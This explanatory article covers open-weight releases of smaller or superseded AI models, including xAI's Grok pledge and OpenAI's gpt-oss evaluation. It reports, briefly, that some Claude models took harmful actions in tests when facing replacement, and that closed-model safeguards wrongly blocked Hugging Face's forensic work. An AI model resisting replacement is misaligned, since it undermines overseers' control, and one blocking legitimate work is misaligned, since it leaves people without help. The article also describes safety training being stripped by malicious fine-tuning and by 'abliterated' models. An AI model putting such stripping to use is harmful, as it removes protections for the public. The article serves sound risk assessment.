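# Releasing smaller or superseded AI models openly while keeping flagships closed

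## What it means to open part of a model range

Many AI developers let the public download some of their models and keep others closed. Opening a model means publishing its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have both open models and closed ones, which customers can use only through an app or a paid programming interface. A company's flagship, the strongest model it offers, tends to stay closed. The models it opens are usually smaller, older, or built for one narrow job.

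This arrangement appeals to companies because they get much of the goodwill and business that openness brings while keeping control of their best product. But as a safety policy, it assumes that a model's size or age is a fair guide to how much harm people could do with it. A developer that misjudges this cannot correct the mistake, because nobody can take back published weights.

### Weights, and what a copy of them allows

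A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to calculate a reply from a prompt. During training, software runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in its 2024 report on open weights that the weights encode what a model has learned, though its architecture and training procedure also affect how well it performs.

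Releasing a model's weights is therefore well short of full disclosure. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include training data and code, such as OLMo, a family of models he helped to build. The downloadable models of Meta and DeepSeek have open weights only. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the distinction matters in practice because the weights alone are enough to repurpose a model but not to rebuild it from scratch, which requires the data and code. This suits a company with a flagship to protect, since it can release a working model without the data and code used to build it.

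A customer of a hosted service sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can see the traffic, refuse a request, close an account, quickly patch the model or withdraw it. Some hosted services also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data to adapt a model to a task. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer still decides which changes to allow, and that customers tend to pay more and have less freedom than they would with an open model.

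Someone who has a model's weights can use and change it without the developer's permission. They can run it on their own machines, which keeps patient records or a bank's files in-house. They can fine-tune it on any data they choose, shrink it by storing each number less precisely (quantisation), remove parameters (pruning) or merge it with another model. They can examine its internal activity as it runs, which some kinds of safety research require. They can also keep using the same version for as long as they need it. Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers retire models so regularly that researchers cannot reproduce earlier results.

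People who download a model can alter its safety training, which has both benefits and risks. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models for part of its investigation. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged the company's forensic work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face also lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose tendency to refuse has been removed. That figure counts uploads, not users or harm, but it suggests that the practice has become routine.

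### Why publication is final

A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot reverse that decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models.

Some remedies remain after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users. Deletion does not stop a determined user, who needs only one surviving copy. In early 2023 Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights were soon circulating online. Later that year the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with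 no central party to receive takedown requests.

Licences do not restore much control either. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used its models anyway.

NTIA observes that large models usually need a commercial data centre, whose operator can receive a legal demand, while a small model can run on a private machine where no intermediary sees it. The spread of small models, which companies publish most readily, is therefore the hardest to limit afterwards.

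Flaws in open models also persist. The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw once for everybody, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Before releasing a model, a developer therefore has to consider both how it behaves now and what people might get out of the same weights later, with better tools and retraining methods that do not exist yet.

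### Size, and why there are two ways to count it

Model size usually means the number of parameters. A dense model uses every parameter at every step of producing text. The small open models in Mistral AI's Mistral 3 family, which have 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, are dense.

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into subnetworks called experts. A routing component selects a few experts at each step, and the parameters that run are called active parameters. Mistral Large 4, the company's biggest model, has 128 experts, of which four run at each step along with one shared expert that always runs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. About 52 billion of its roughly 1,000 billion parameters are therefore active.

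The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each step takes, while the total number determines how much memory the machine needs, because the router may select any expert at the next step. Compared with Mistral's 14-billion-parameter dense model, Large 4 needs a little under four times the computation per step but about seventy times the memory, if both store their numbers at the same precision. All the examples in Mistral's documentation run it on eight graphics processors. A low active count makes a model cheaper to run for someone who already owns the hardware, but it does not help the model fit on a laptop.

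Neither count measures ability. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others. They treat size as an imperfect proxy for capability.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can make the student more capable than its size would suggest. Meta designed its Llama 4 family of April 2025 partly around this method. According to TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race*, Meta intended Behemoth, with two trillion parameters, as a teacher for smaller models, and kept it in preview while releasing Maverick (400 billion) and Scout (109 billion) for download. An open model may thus have much in common with a closed model from the same family, even one many times its size.

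Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model, can undo the developer's safeguards, whether or not the user intends it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's safeguards. The version people eventually misuse may therefore differ a lot from the one the developer tested and released, so some developers now try the attack themselves before release. They train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it and then measure the result, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. (Adversarial training, by contrast, hardens a model against hostile inputs.) OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, its small open models of August 2025, and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its high-capability thresholds. Such a test shows how far one team got with its methods and budget, and a better attacker may get further.

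### Four ways to open part of a range

A company can publish a smaller sibling of its flagship, a model that has fewer parameters but shares data, methods or a teacher model with it. Meta did so in August 2026 with the Muse Glimmer models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta designed them to run on a laptop.

A company can also wait until its flagship has a successor and then publish the old one, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has pledged to do with its Grok models. The released model is full-size and was once the company's best, and the case for releasing it depends on what has happened elsewhere in the field since then.

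When a company delays releasing a model's weights, it sells the model first as a hosted service and publishes the weights later, sometimes within weeks. The model need not be obsolete by then. Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, when it was still the company's largest model. According to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, Mistral says it improved the model in between, notably in coding and defensive security, so any tests of the preview were run on a slightly different model from the one people can now download.

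Last, a company can open a narrow tool and keep its general models closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a written safety policy, is an example.

A release can fit more than one of these descriptions. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and published a version of it, Muse Spark Open, in October. This is a case of delayed weights and, if Meta had a stronger model by then, also of a superseded flagship. The technology commentator Siegler thinks American companies in general now make a habit of releasing a closed model, letting it circulate for a while, and then opening it.

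### Why companies do it

Companies have commercial reasons to release model weights for free. Free weights attract developers, who build products and habits around a company's models. According to TechTarget, Meta gained more from Llama's wide user base than it would have from selling the models. Free weights also push down what rivals can charge. Lambert connects this with an old idea in the software business, that a firm profits when the things its customers need alongside its own product become cheap. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud servers loses little when models are free, unlike a competitor that depends on selling access to them.

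Open models let developers reach customers who cannot use a hosted service because law or confidentiality keeps their data on their own premises. Openness probably also helps with recruitment, since researchers like outsiders to see and use their work, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Lambert lists a distinctive career path among his reasons for building open models.

A company can open part of its model range without giving up its hosting income. Mistral's licence for Large 4, for example, lets businesses modify the model and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell access to it as a service must negotiate a separate agreement.

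Developers defend the safety of these releases by saying that the model trails the frontier, so someone who wanted to do harm could already find a better one. They also say that the model's hazardous abilities fall below a fixed level that would rule out release no matter what else was available.

### Marginal risk

Saying that a model trails the frontier compares it with other models, and that comparison should measure what is usually called marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues, who gave the idea its standard form, measure it against closed models and older technology such as web search. A model adds little risk by providing instructions that people can already find in a minute with a search engine.

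How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an open model is as good at writing malware as the best closed model and much better than anything else people can download. It adds nothing to what the closed model can do, but the closed model is monitored and refuses some requests, so the open model adds a great deal to what an attacker could run in private. NTIA tries to deal with this by counting a risk as marginal only if it exceeds what closed models pose, exceeds what lesser models and non-AI tools pose, and goes beyond what already-published weights make possible.

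Kapoor and colleagues also set out six steps for the assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, gathers evidence of what the release would add, estimates how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps in early 2024 to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, they found that most studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. Models have changed a great deal since then. But most of the evidence still comes from models that are already out, a difficulty NTIA raised the same year, and it gives only a limited indication of what the next model will add.

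NTIA also warns against using the concept to justify publishing an unsafe model on the grounds that equally unsafe ones exist. Bengio and colleagues have a related worry that small increments add up. If each open release can do five more of a hundred hazardous tasks than the one before it, eight releases add forty tasks, even though no single step looks alarming.

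## xAI's pledge to open each superseded Grok model

Elon Musk has promised several times that xAI will publish the weights of each Grok model once a newer one has replaced it. So far the company has done so with one retired flagship, Grok 2.5. It had earlier published Grok-1 while that was still its current model. Musk's date for Grok 3 was February 2026, but xAI had not published the weights by late November.

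When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said xAI's general rule was to open the previous version once the next was "fully out", The Independent reported. He said xAI would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was "mature and stable", which he expected to take a few months.

### Two releases and a missed date

xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, six days after Musk announced that it would. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, described a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, a quarter of them active at each step. The download came to 318 gigabytes and probably needed about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. xAI released only the base model, meaning the model before the extra training that turns it into a chatbot, so people did not get quite the same Grok that subscribers to X were using.

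The Grok chatbot had been public for about four and a half months, since 3 November 2023, when the model's weights came out. xAI did not announce Grok-1.5 until later that March, which contradicts TechBriefly's later description of Grok-1 as a previous generation opened after its replacement was established. Grok-1 was a very large open model for its time but not the best one. By the developers' own figures, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, open since February, scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

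The second release came in August 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes Musk's announcement that Grok 2.5 "was our best model last year" and that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months". xAI's model card on Hugging Face, titled *Grok 2*, describes "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024" and never mentions a version 2.5. The released model was a year old, counting from Grok 2's first appearance in August 2024. If the files come from a later revision, as Musk's number suggests, they were still at least seven or eight months old.

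By that time Grok 3 had been out for six months and Grok 4 for about one, so the model xAI opened was two generations behind its flagship. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* named four Chinese models, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, as the leading open models that month. All four came out in 2025, and Grok 2 was almost certainly weaker than any of them.

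The model was also awkward to run. Beebom gives its size as 268 billion parameters, and xAI's instructions call for eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. At one point, Hugging Face showed 7,813 downloads over a month and no commercial host offering the model. That is a small audience for a former flagship, but the download count alone can't show how much was due to the model's age rather than its hardware requirements and licence.

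The six months Musk had given for opening Grok 3 ended in late February 2026. xAI had announced the model on 17 February 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), so it would have been about a year old if released on time, much as Grok 2 was. In early February 2026, Musk answered "Yes" when asked on X whether Grok 3 would be open. TechBriefly reported that this "fulfills" the earlier pledge, but Musk had only repeated it.

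It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* found no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face in July 2026, months after the promised release window had closed. In November, Hugging Face's chief executive was still urging Musk to open Grok. Late that month, Grok-1 and Grok 2 were still the only Grok models with published weights. Grok 3 was by then 21 months old, and xAI had launched Grok 4 more than 16 months earlier.

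xAI did publish other things in the meantime. It's FOSS lists the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, which xAI released in January 2026 and substantially updated in May, and the source code of Grok Build, a coding agent, in July. The site's verdict is that Musk's record on openness is mixed, since he has kept some of these promises and let others lapse.

### The licence and the missing safety tests

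xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material and that the licensor cannot withdraw at will. For Grok 2.5 the company wrote its own terms, and they are a good deal tighter.

xAI's licence, last revised on 4 November 2025, allows anyone to use and modify the model for research and other non-commercial purposes (xAI, 2025). Businesses may use it only if they and their affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which requires them to obey the law, avoid harming people or property, and respect the model's guardrails. Beebom called the licence non-commercial, which overstates the restriction. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* described it more accurately at the time of release as free for research and open to commercial users who accept xAI's guidelines.

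More unusually, users may not train, create or improve any general-purpose AI model with Grok 2 or its outputs, except by modifying Grok 2 itself. This rules out distillation into a competitor's model. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg, quoted in Deccan Chronicle, said the licence had "some anti-competitive terms". The ban on training with outputs is inconsistent with a later clause, under which the agreement places no restrictions on any use of the model's outputs. A company that trained a rival model on text from Grok 2 could therefore at least argue that it had not breached the licence.

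xAI can revoke the licence, and the licence ends automatically if a user breaches it, after which the user must delete every copy. It also ends if the user joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the user is responding to a suit that someone else filed first. A newspaper that ran Grok 2 on its own servers and then sued xAI over training data would therefore lose the right to use it. These terms matter to a business deciding whether to build on the model, but hardly to someone with bad intentions.

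xAI published no results of safety testing with either set of weights. The README file in xAI's *grok-1* repository is 975 bytes long, roughly the length of a paragraph. The Grok 2 card covers how to download the files, start a server and send a test prompt. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry, an outside assessment of how open the release is, likewise found only usage information on the card, and no paper, data description or training code. The company may have tested the models privately, but outsiders have no results to check.

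The licence instead makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures", including filters and human oversight. This is reasonable for a company building a customer service tool, because the company knows its customers and xAI does not. It does not help against deliberate misuse, because the user responsible for the safety measures is the one misusing the model.

### What should trigger a release

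Musk has in effect announced two different rules for when xAI will open a superseded Grok model. In February 2025 the release depended on the state of the next model, but in August 2025 he tied it to a date instead.

Anybody can check whether a company has met a release date. It's FOSS could tell that xAI had missed its February 2026 date just by looking at Hugging Face. But a date doesn't show what the model can do. If Grok 3 had no dangerous abilities at launch, waiting a year added nothing to safety, and any it did have were still there a year later. Better defences or stronger open rivals may emerge during the wait, though they may not be enough to make a release safe. A date chosen in advance assumes that those changes will have happened by then.

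Opening a model only once its successor is established suits xAI's business, since the company never has to give away its best product. But outsiders can't easily check whether xAI is keeping the pledge, because xAI alone decides when a model is "mature and stable". Musk guessed that Grok 3 would reach that point in a few months, and xAI released Grok 2's weights six months after Grok 3 launched. The rule also makes the age of the opened model depend on how quickly the company ships. xAI launched Grok 4 about five months after Grok 3, so under a strict reading it could have had to release Grok 3's weights before the model was six months old.

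Musk's rule also does not specify whether every new version supersedes the one before it. xAI followed Grok 4 with smaller releases, including Grok 4.1 Fast in November 2025 and Grok 4.7 in September 2026. xAI could treat Grok 4 as superseded by Grok 4.7 or as current until Grok 5 arrives.

A capability trigger would tie a model's release to its abilities, and a company could define one in two ways. It could release a model once another developer's open model matches it on agreed tests. Grok 2 would probably have met that condition before August 2025, given how many stronger open models were already available. Or the company could release a model only if its dangerous abilities stay below a fixed level, even after adversarial fine-tuning. The model's age would then not matter, so one that passed could be released openly on launch day and one that failed might stay closed permanently.

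Both versions require measurements, which a fixed date does not. Someone has to choose the tests, run them on a model that only the company holds, and decide what counts as passing. Developers evaluate their own models unless they let outsiders in, and they can revise a threshold that has become inconvenient. I think a company could still combine these triggers with a date. It could promise to release a model at twelve months if it passes a named test, and to publish the test results either way. Outsiders could then check whether the company met the date, and the results would explain a missed one. Musk attached no such condition to Grok 3, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company held it back out of caution or did not get round to releasing it.

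Nothing enforces any version of the pledge. Musk made it in a livestream and in posts on X, and people who hoped to download Grok 3 would struggle to show that he owed them anything. Breaking it mostly damages his credibility. When Musk promised in July 2026 to open all of X's code, the YouTuber JerryRigEverything replied, "Don't you say this every few months?"

Some software companies commit to opening their code by writing a future date into the licence, when the code becomes open without any further decision. This works because customers already have the code. Nobody outside xAI has Grok 3's weights, so a similar clause would have no effect until xAI released them. To bind itself, xAI would have to sign an enforceable contract or deposit the weights with a third party instructed to release them. Either step would make it harder to withhold the weights if late testing revealed a serious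 danger, which is a good reason to leave xAI some discretion.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Musk has said more about when xAI will open its models than about why. He presented the policy as the company's general approach, and the 2025 announcements contain no claim that older models are safe because they are old. People who describe the pledge as a safety policy are therefore adding their own interpretation.

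Musk's most likely motive is his rivalry with OpenAI, though this is an inference. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* described the pledge as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI, whose GPT-4 remained closed. The timing supports that interpretation. Musk sued OpenAI less than two weeks before he announced that xAI would open Grok-1, and he had just made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI when he promised to open Grok 2. Giving away a superseded model also loses xAI little revenue, since few customers will pay for it once a better one is available.

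The reasons for the delay with Grok 3 are more speculative. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. If so, opening Grok 3 would give competitors a model closely related to a newer product, which was much less true of Grok 2. Grok 3 would also be about eleven times the size of Grok 2, so few people could run it.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI the month the weights were due. TechBriefly also reported that 37 state attorneys general were taking coordinated action against xAI over content moderation, and that California regulators had ordered it to fix problems with its image generation. Lawyers might well advise a company in that position against publishing weights that can't be withdrawn once released. But neither Musk nor xAI has publicly given any of these as the reason.

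### Withdrawing or preserving retired models

Other companies retire their flagships without opening them. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and has not published its weights. When a company withdraws a hosted model altogether, the public can no longer use it, even if the company keeps a copy. Researchers cannot repeat experiments on it, as Kapoor and colleagues complained, and customers who built products around its behavior have to adapt to a replacement.

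In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, but not to publishing them. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses. Its stated reasons include that old models are valuable to researchers and to users attached to them, that models might have morally relevant interests, and that replacing models could be a safety risk, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement.

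Anthropic keeps the weights of old Claude models instead of deleting them, so it could still open one in ten years if that looked safe by then. In the meantime, outsiders depend on the company's goodwill for any access. Anthropic's promise is also harder to check than Musk's, because only Anthropic knows whether its archive is complete, while anyone can see that Grok 3 is missing from Hugging Face.

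## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a small open model tested for worst-case misuse

OpenAI considered releasing a small open language model nearly three years before it did so. On 1 October 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about a model with roughly the ability of GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, that August. In the email, which surfaced in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman explained that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to get funding (quoted in Willison, 2026).

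GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so OpenAI would have given up little by openly releasing an equivalent model. Discouraging other releases could have been a safety measure, since fewer developers would publish weights, but the remark about funding suggests the motive was competition. OpenAI did not go ahead, but Meta's first LLaMA models were circulating online about five months after the email. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests.

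When OpenAI released open language models in August 2025, several Chinese developers already offered strong ones. Altman had hoped to keep such models from appearing, but OpenAI now cited them as a reason its own release would do little harm.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, so only some of their parameters are active at each step. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters at a time, and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI stores most of the weights at a little over four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.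 Grok 2, which xAI opened later the same month, needs eight processors.

OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy and under Apache 2.0, the licence xAI had chosen for Grok-1. Unlike xAI's terms for Grok 2, Apache 2.0 does not prohibit companies from training rival models on the outputs.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the company trained both models using techniques informed by o3, its leading reasoning model that spring, with a final stage similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller closed model. It claims that gpt-oss-120b reaches "near-parity" with o4-mini on the main reasoning tests and matches or beats it at competitive programming. But the scores published by The Decoder are lower for gpt-oss-120b than for o4-mini, at 2622 against 2719 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 62% against 69% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The open model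 also has less factual knowledge. On a set of questions about people, OpenAI found that it gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

GPT-5, the new flagship, arrived two days after gpt-oss. OpenAI compared its open models with older closed ones, mostly from the o-series, but its launch figures for GPT-5 allow a rough comparison under somewhat different test conditions. The two were close in competition mathematics: on the 2025 AIME papers without tools, GPT-5 scored 94.6% and gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5%. The gap was wider in coding, which gave people a good reason to pay for GPT-5 for that work. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about twelve points more than the open model, and 88% on the Aider Polyglot code-editing test, where gpt-oss-120b scored 44.4%.

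That suited OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company saw open models as complementary to its other products (Fortune, 2025). The open models handle only text, and in its announcement, OpenAI directs customers who want images or built-in tools to its paid service.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all five of them at OpenAI, pointed out that refusal rates describe the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will retrain it first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, they adversarially fine-tuned it in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because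 they judged the model too far below the worrying level for extra training to get it there.

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That restriction has to come mostly from a lack of know-how, since the attacker could afford the computing. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at a plausible rental price of two dollars an hour.

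The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Anyone who can carry out this step can therefore bypass the safety training in gpt-oss.

The team then tried to raise the model's ability. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while working through public and private biology datasets. They also made a synthetic dataset of laboratory procedures with planted errors, because in early experiments the model had trailed human experts most at finding such errors. For cybersecurity, they gave the model a computer terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system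 to recover a hidden string of text.

The main closed model used for comparison was o3. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The open models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, none of which the team fine-tuned. The team also tried Perplexity's Deep Research product, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much web browsing added to an open model.

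### What the retrained models could do

Wallace and colleagues used four biology tests of their own, with PhD-level biologists' scores as a reference. Most model scores appear only in charts, so the table gives the human baselines and the direction of each comparison.

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower, though above the experts | Within noise of all three |
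| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 54%; median expert 42% | Lower, and below both baselines | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower, and below the baseline | Clearly above all three |

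The model was good at answering written questions and poor at working out why an experiment had failed. The difference matters because a novice with correct instructions will still run into trouble at the bench and need help. OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench for this study to test whether models can provide that help. Experts wrote down 52 procedures that they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, then introduced errors for the models to find.

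SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. On average across four of them, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI reports in the model card that SecureBio judged gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 in a wider assessment that included manual attempts to misuse the model.

The team also had many copies of the model vote on an answer, but this did not raise its biology scores. OpenAI's main precaution during the original training had done little to lower those scores. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction and was about equally strong in general. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, since an attacker who put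 the biology data back might also gain little. But they also list restoring the filtered documents among the things that could make the model more dangerous, and they did not try it.

The cybersecurity training had less effect. On professional-level challenges that the team had kept out of the training data, the retrained model improved by less than the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3 in the model card's version of the test, which allows twelve attempts at each challenge. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, every model scored zero without hints.

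The gains in biology had come largely from removing refusals and adding the browser, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The retrained version did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. It mostly failed because it spent too long on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or dropped a promising approach too early.

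### Below a threshold, and close to what was already available

OpenAI's first argument for releasing gpt-oss-120b was that the model fell below a fixed level of danger. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets that level, called High, for each kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

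No benchmark directly measures whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so the argument relies on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High, and the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most tests, so it should be below High too. This reasoning is reasonable, but o3 was not far below the threshold. In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of being able to help novices in this way. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses and acts on the web, as High in biology as a precaution, and it did the same with GPT-5. OpenAI thus openly released a model that performed close to o3, while offering the models it thought might be High only through its own servers.

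The other argument is based on how gpt-oss compares with the models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, OpenAI found at least one other open model that scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The retrained version scored highest overall among the open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the others or given them the same tools. Doing so would probably have narrowed the gap.

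The result of this comparison depended a good deal on timing. When SecureBio began its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model, and the retrained gpt-oss generally beat it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out in July 2025, partway through the work. According to OpenAI, those two models advanced the open state of the art enough that gpt-oss no longer moved it significantly. If OpenAI had released the same weights in June, its case for releasing the model would have been weaker.

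The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions. A model might stay below High and still be far ahead of anything else people can download, or it might exceed High when three equally dangerous models are already out. OpenAI claimed both points for gpt-oss, so it did not have to choose between them. Wallace and colleagues say that developers should look at the absolute level as well as the comparison because, like Bengio and colleagues, they worry that small steps add up.

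In biology, gpt-oss may itself have been one of those steps. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release could add a small amount of new biological capability to what was openly available. The clearest evidence comes from TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the retrained model beat the other open models by more than chance would explain. The model card gives the more reassuring conclusion that gpt-oss would not *significantly* advance open models in biology. The two conclusions are compatible because a gain can be real but too small to count as significant, and OpenAI decided to accept a small gain.

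OpenAI appears to have accepted the added risk because the model stayed below High and the gain was small compared with the uncertainty in the tests. It did not specify how large a gain would have stopped the release. It also described benefits, such as health advice nearly as good as o3's for places where cost or privacy rules out a hosted service, but did not formally weigh these against the added risk. Wallace and colleagues say their study informed the decision but did not settle it.

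### Could an attacker do better?

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have fallen short of a true worst case in several ways. Their training data was fairly small and covered some skills much better than others. For instance, the cybersecurity set included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have got better results from systems that track progress and assign subtasks to separate agents.

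OpenAI can reply that it used its own reinforcement learning software, which few attackers could match, and that it tried other ways to improve gpt-oss after the main training. These included training it on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and having it propose several next actions and pick the best. None of the extra cybersecurity methods added more than four percentage points or raised the model to o3's level.

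Three outside parties also reviewed the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Besides changes to the write-up, the review led to the additional training on faulty lab procedures and the new TroubleshootingBench.

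OpenAI turned down the other three urgent recommendations. The reviewers wanted it to apply the pick-the-best method to every test, which OpenAI expected to bring little benefit. They also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it matches real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought this would leave a large gap in the assessment.

The third request OpenAI declined is the most relevant to companies that keep some models closed. By OpenAI's account, the reviewers asked for a combined score showing how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse. An attacker might use the stronger closed model for every step that looks innocent and gpt-oss for the few steps the closed model blocks. OpenAI answered that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the score would reveal little. That is a fair point about those tests,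 but a weak open model could still help someone who also has access to a strong closed one, and scoring each model separately won't show this.

### Later tools, and the limits of the tests

Even a perfect test could have covered only the methods available in August 2025. The cybersecurity results seem especially likely to become outdated, because many of the failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and better software could plausibly fix some of them. Cheaper computing would also help by making repeated attempts more practical. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make them unnoticed.

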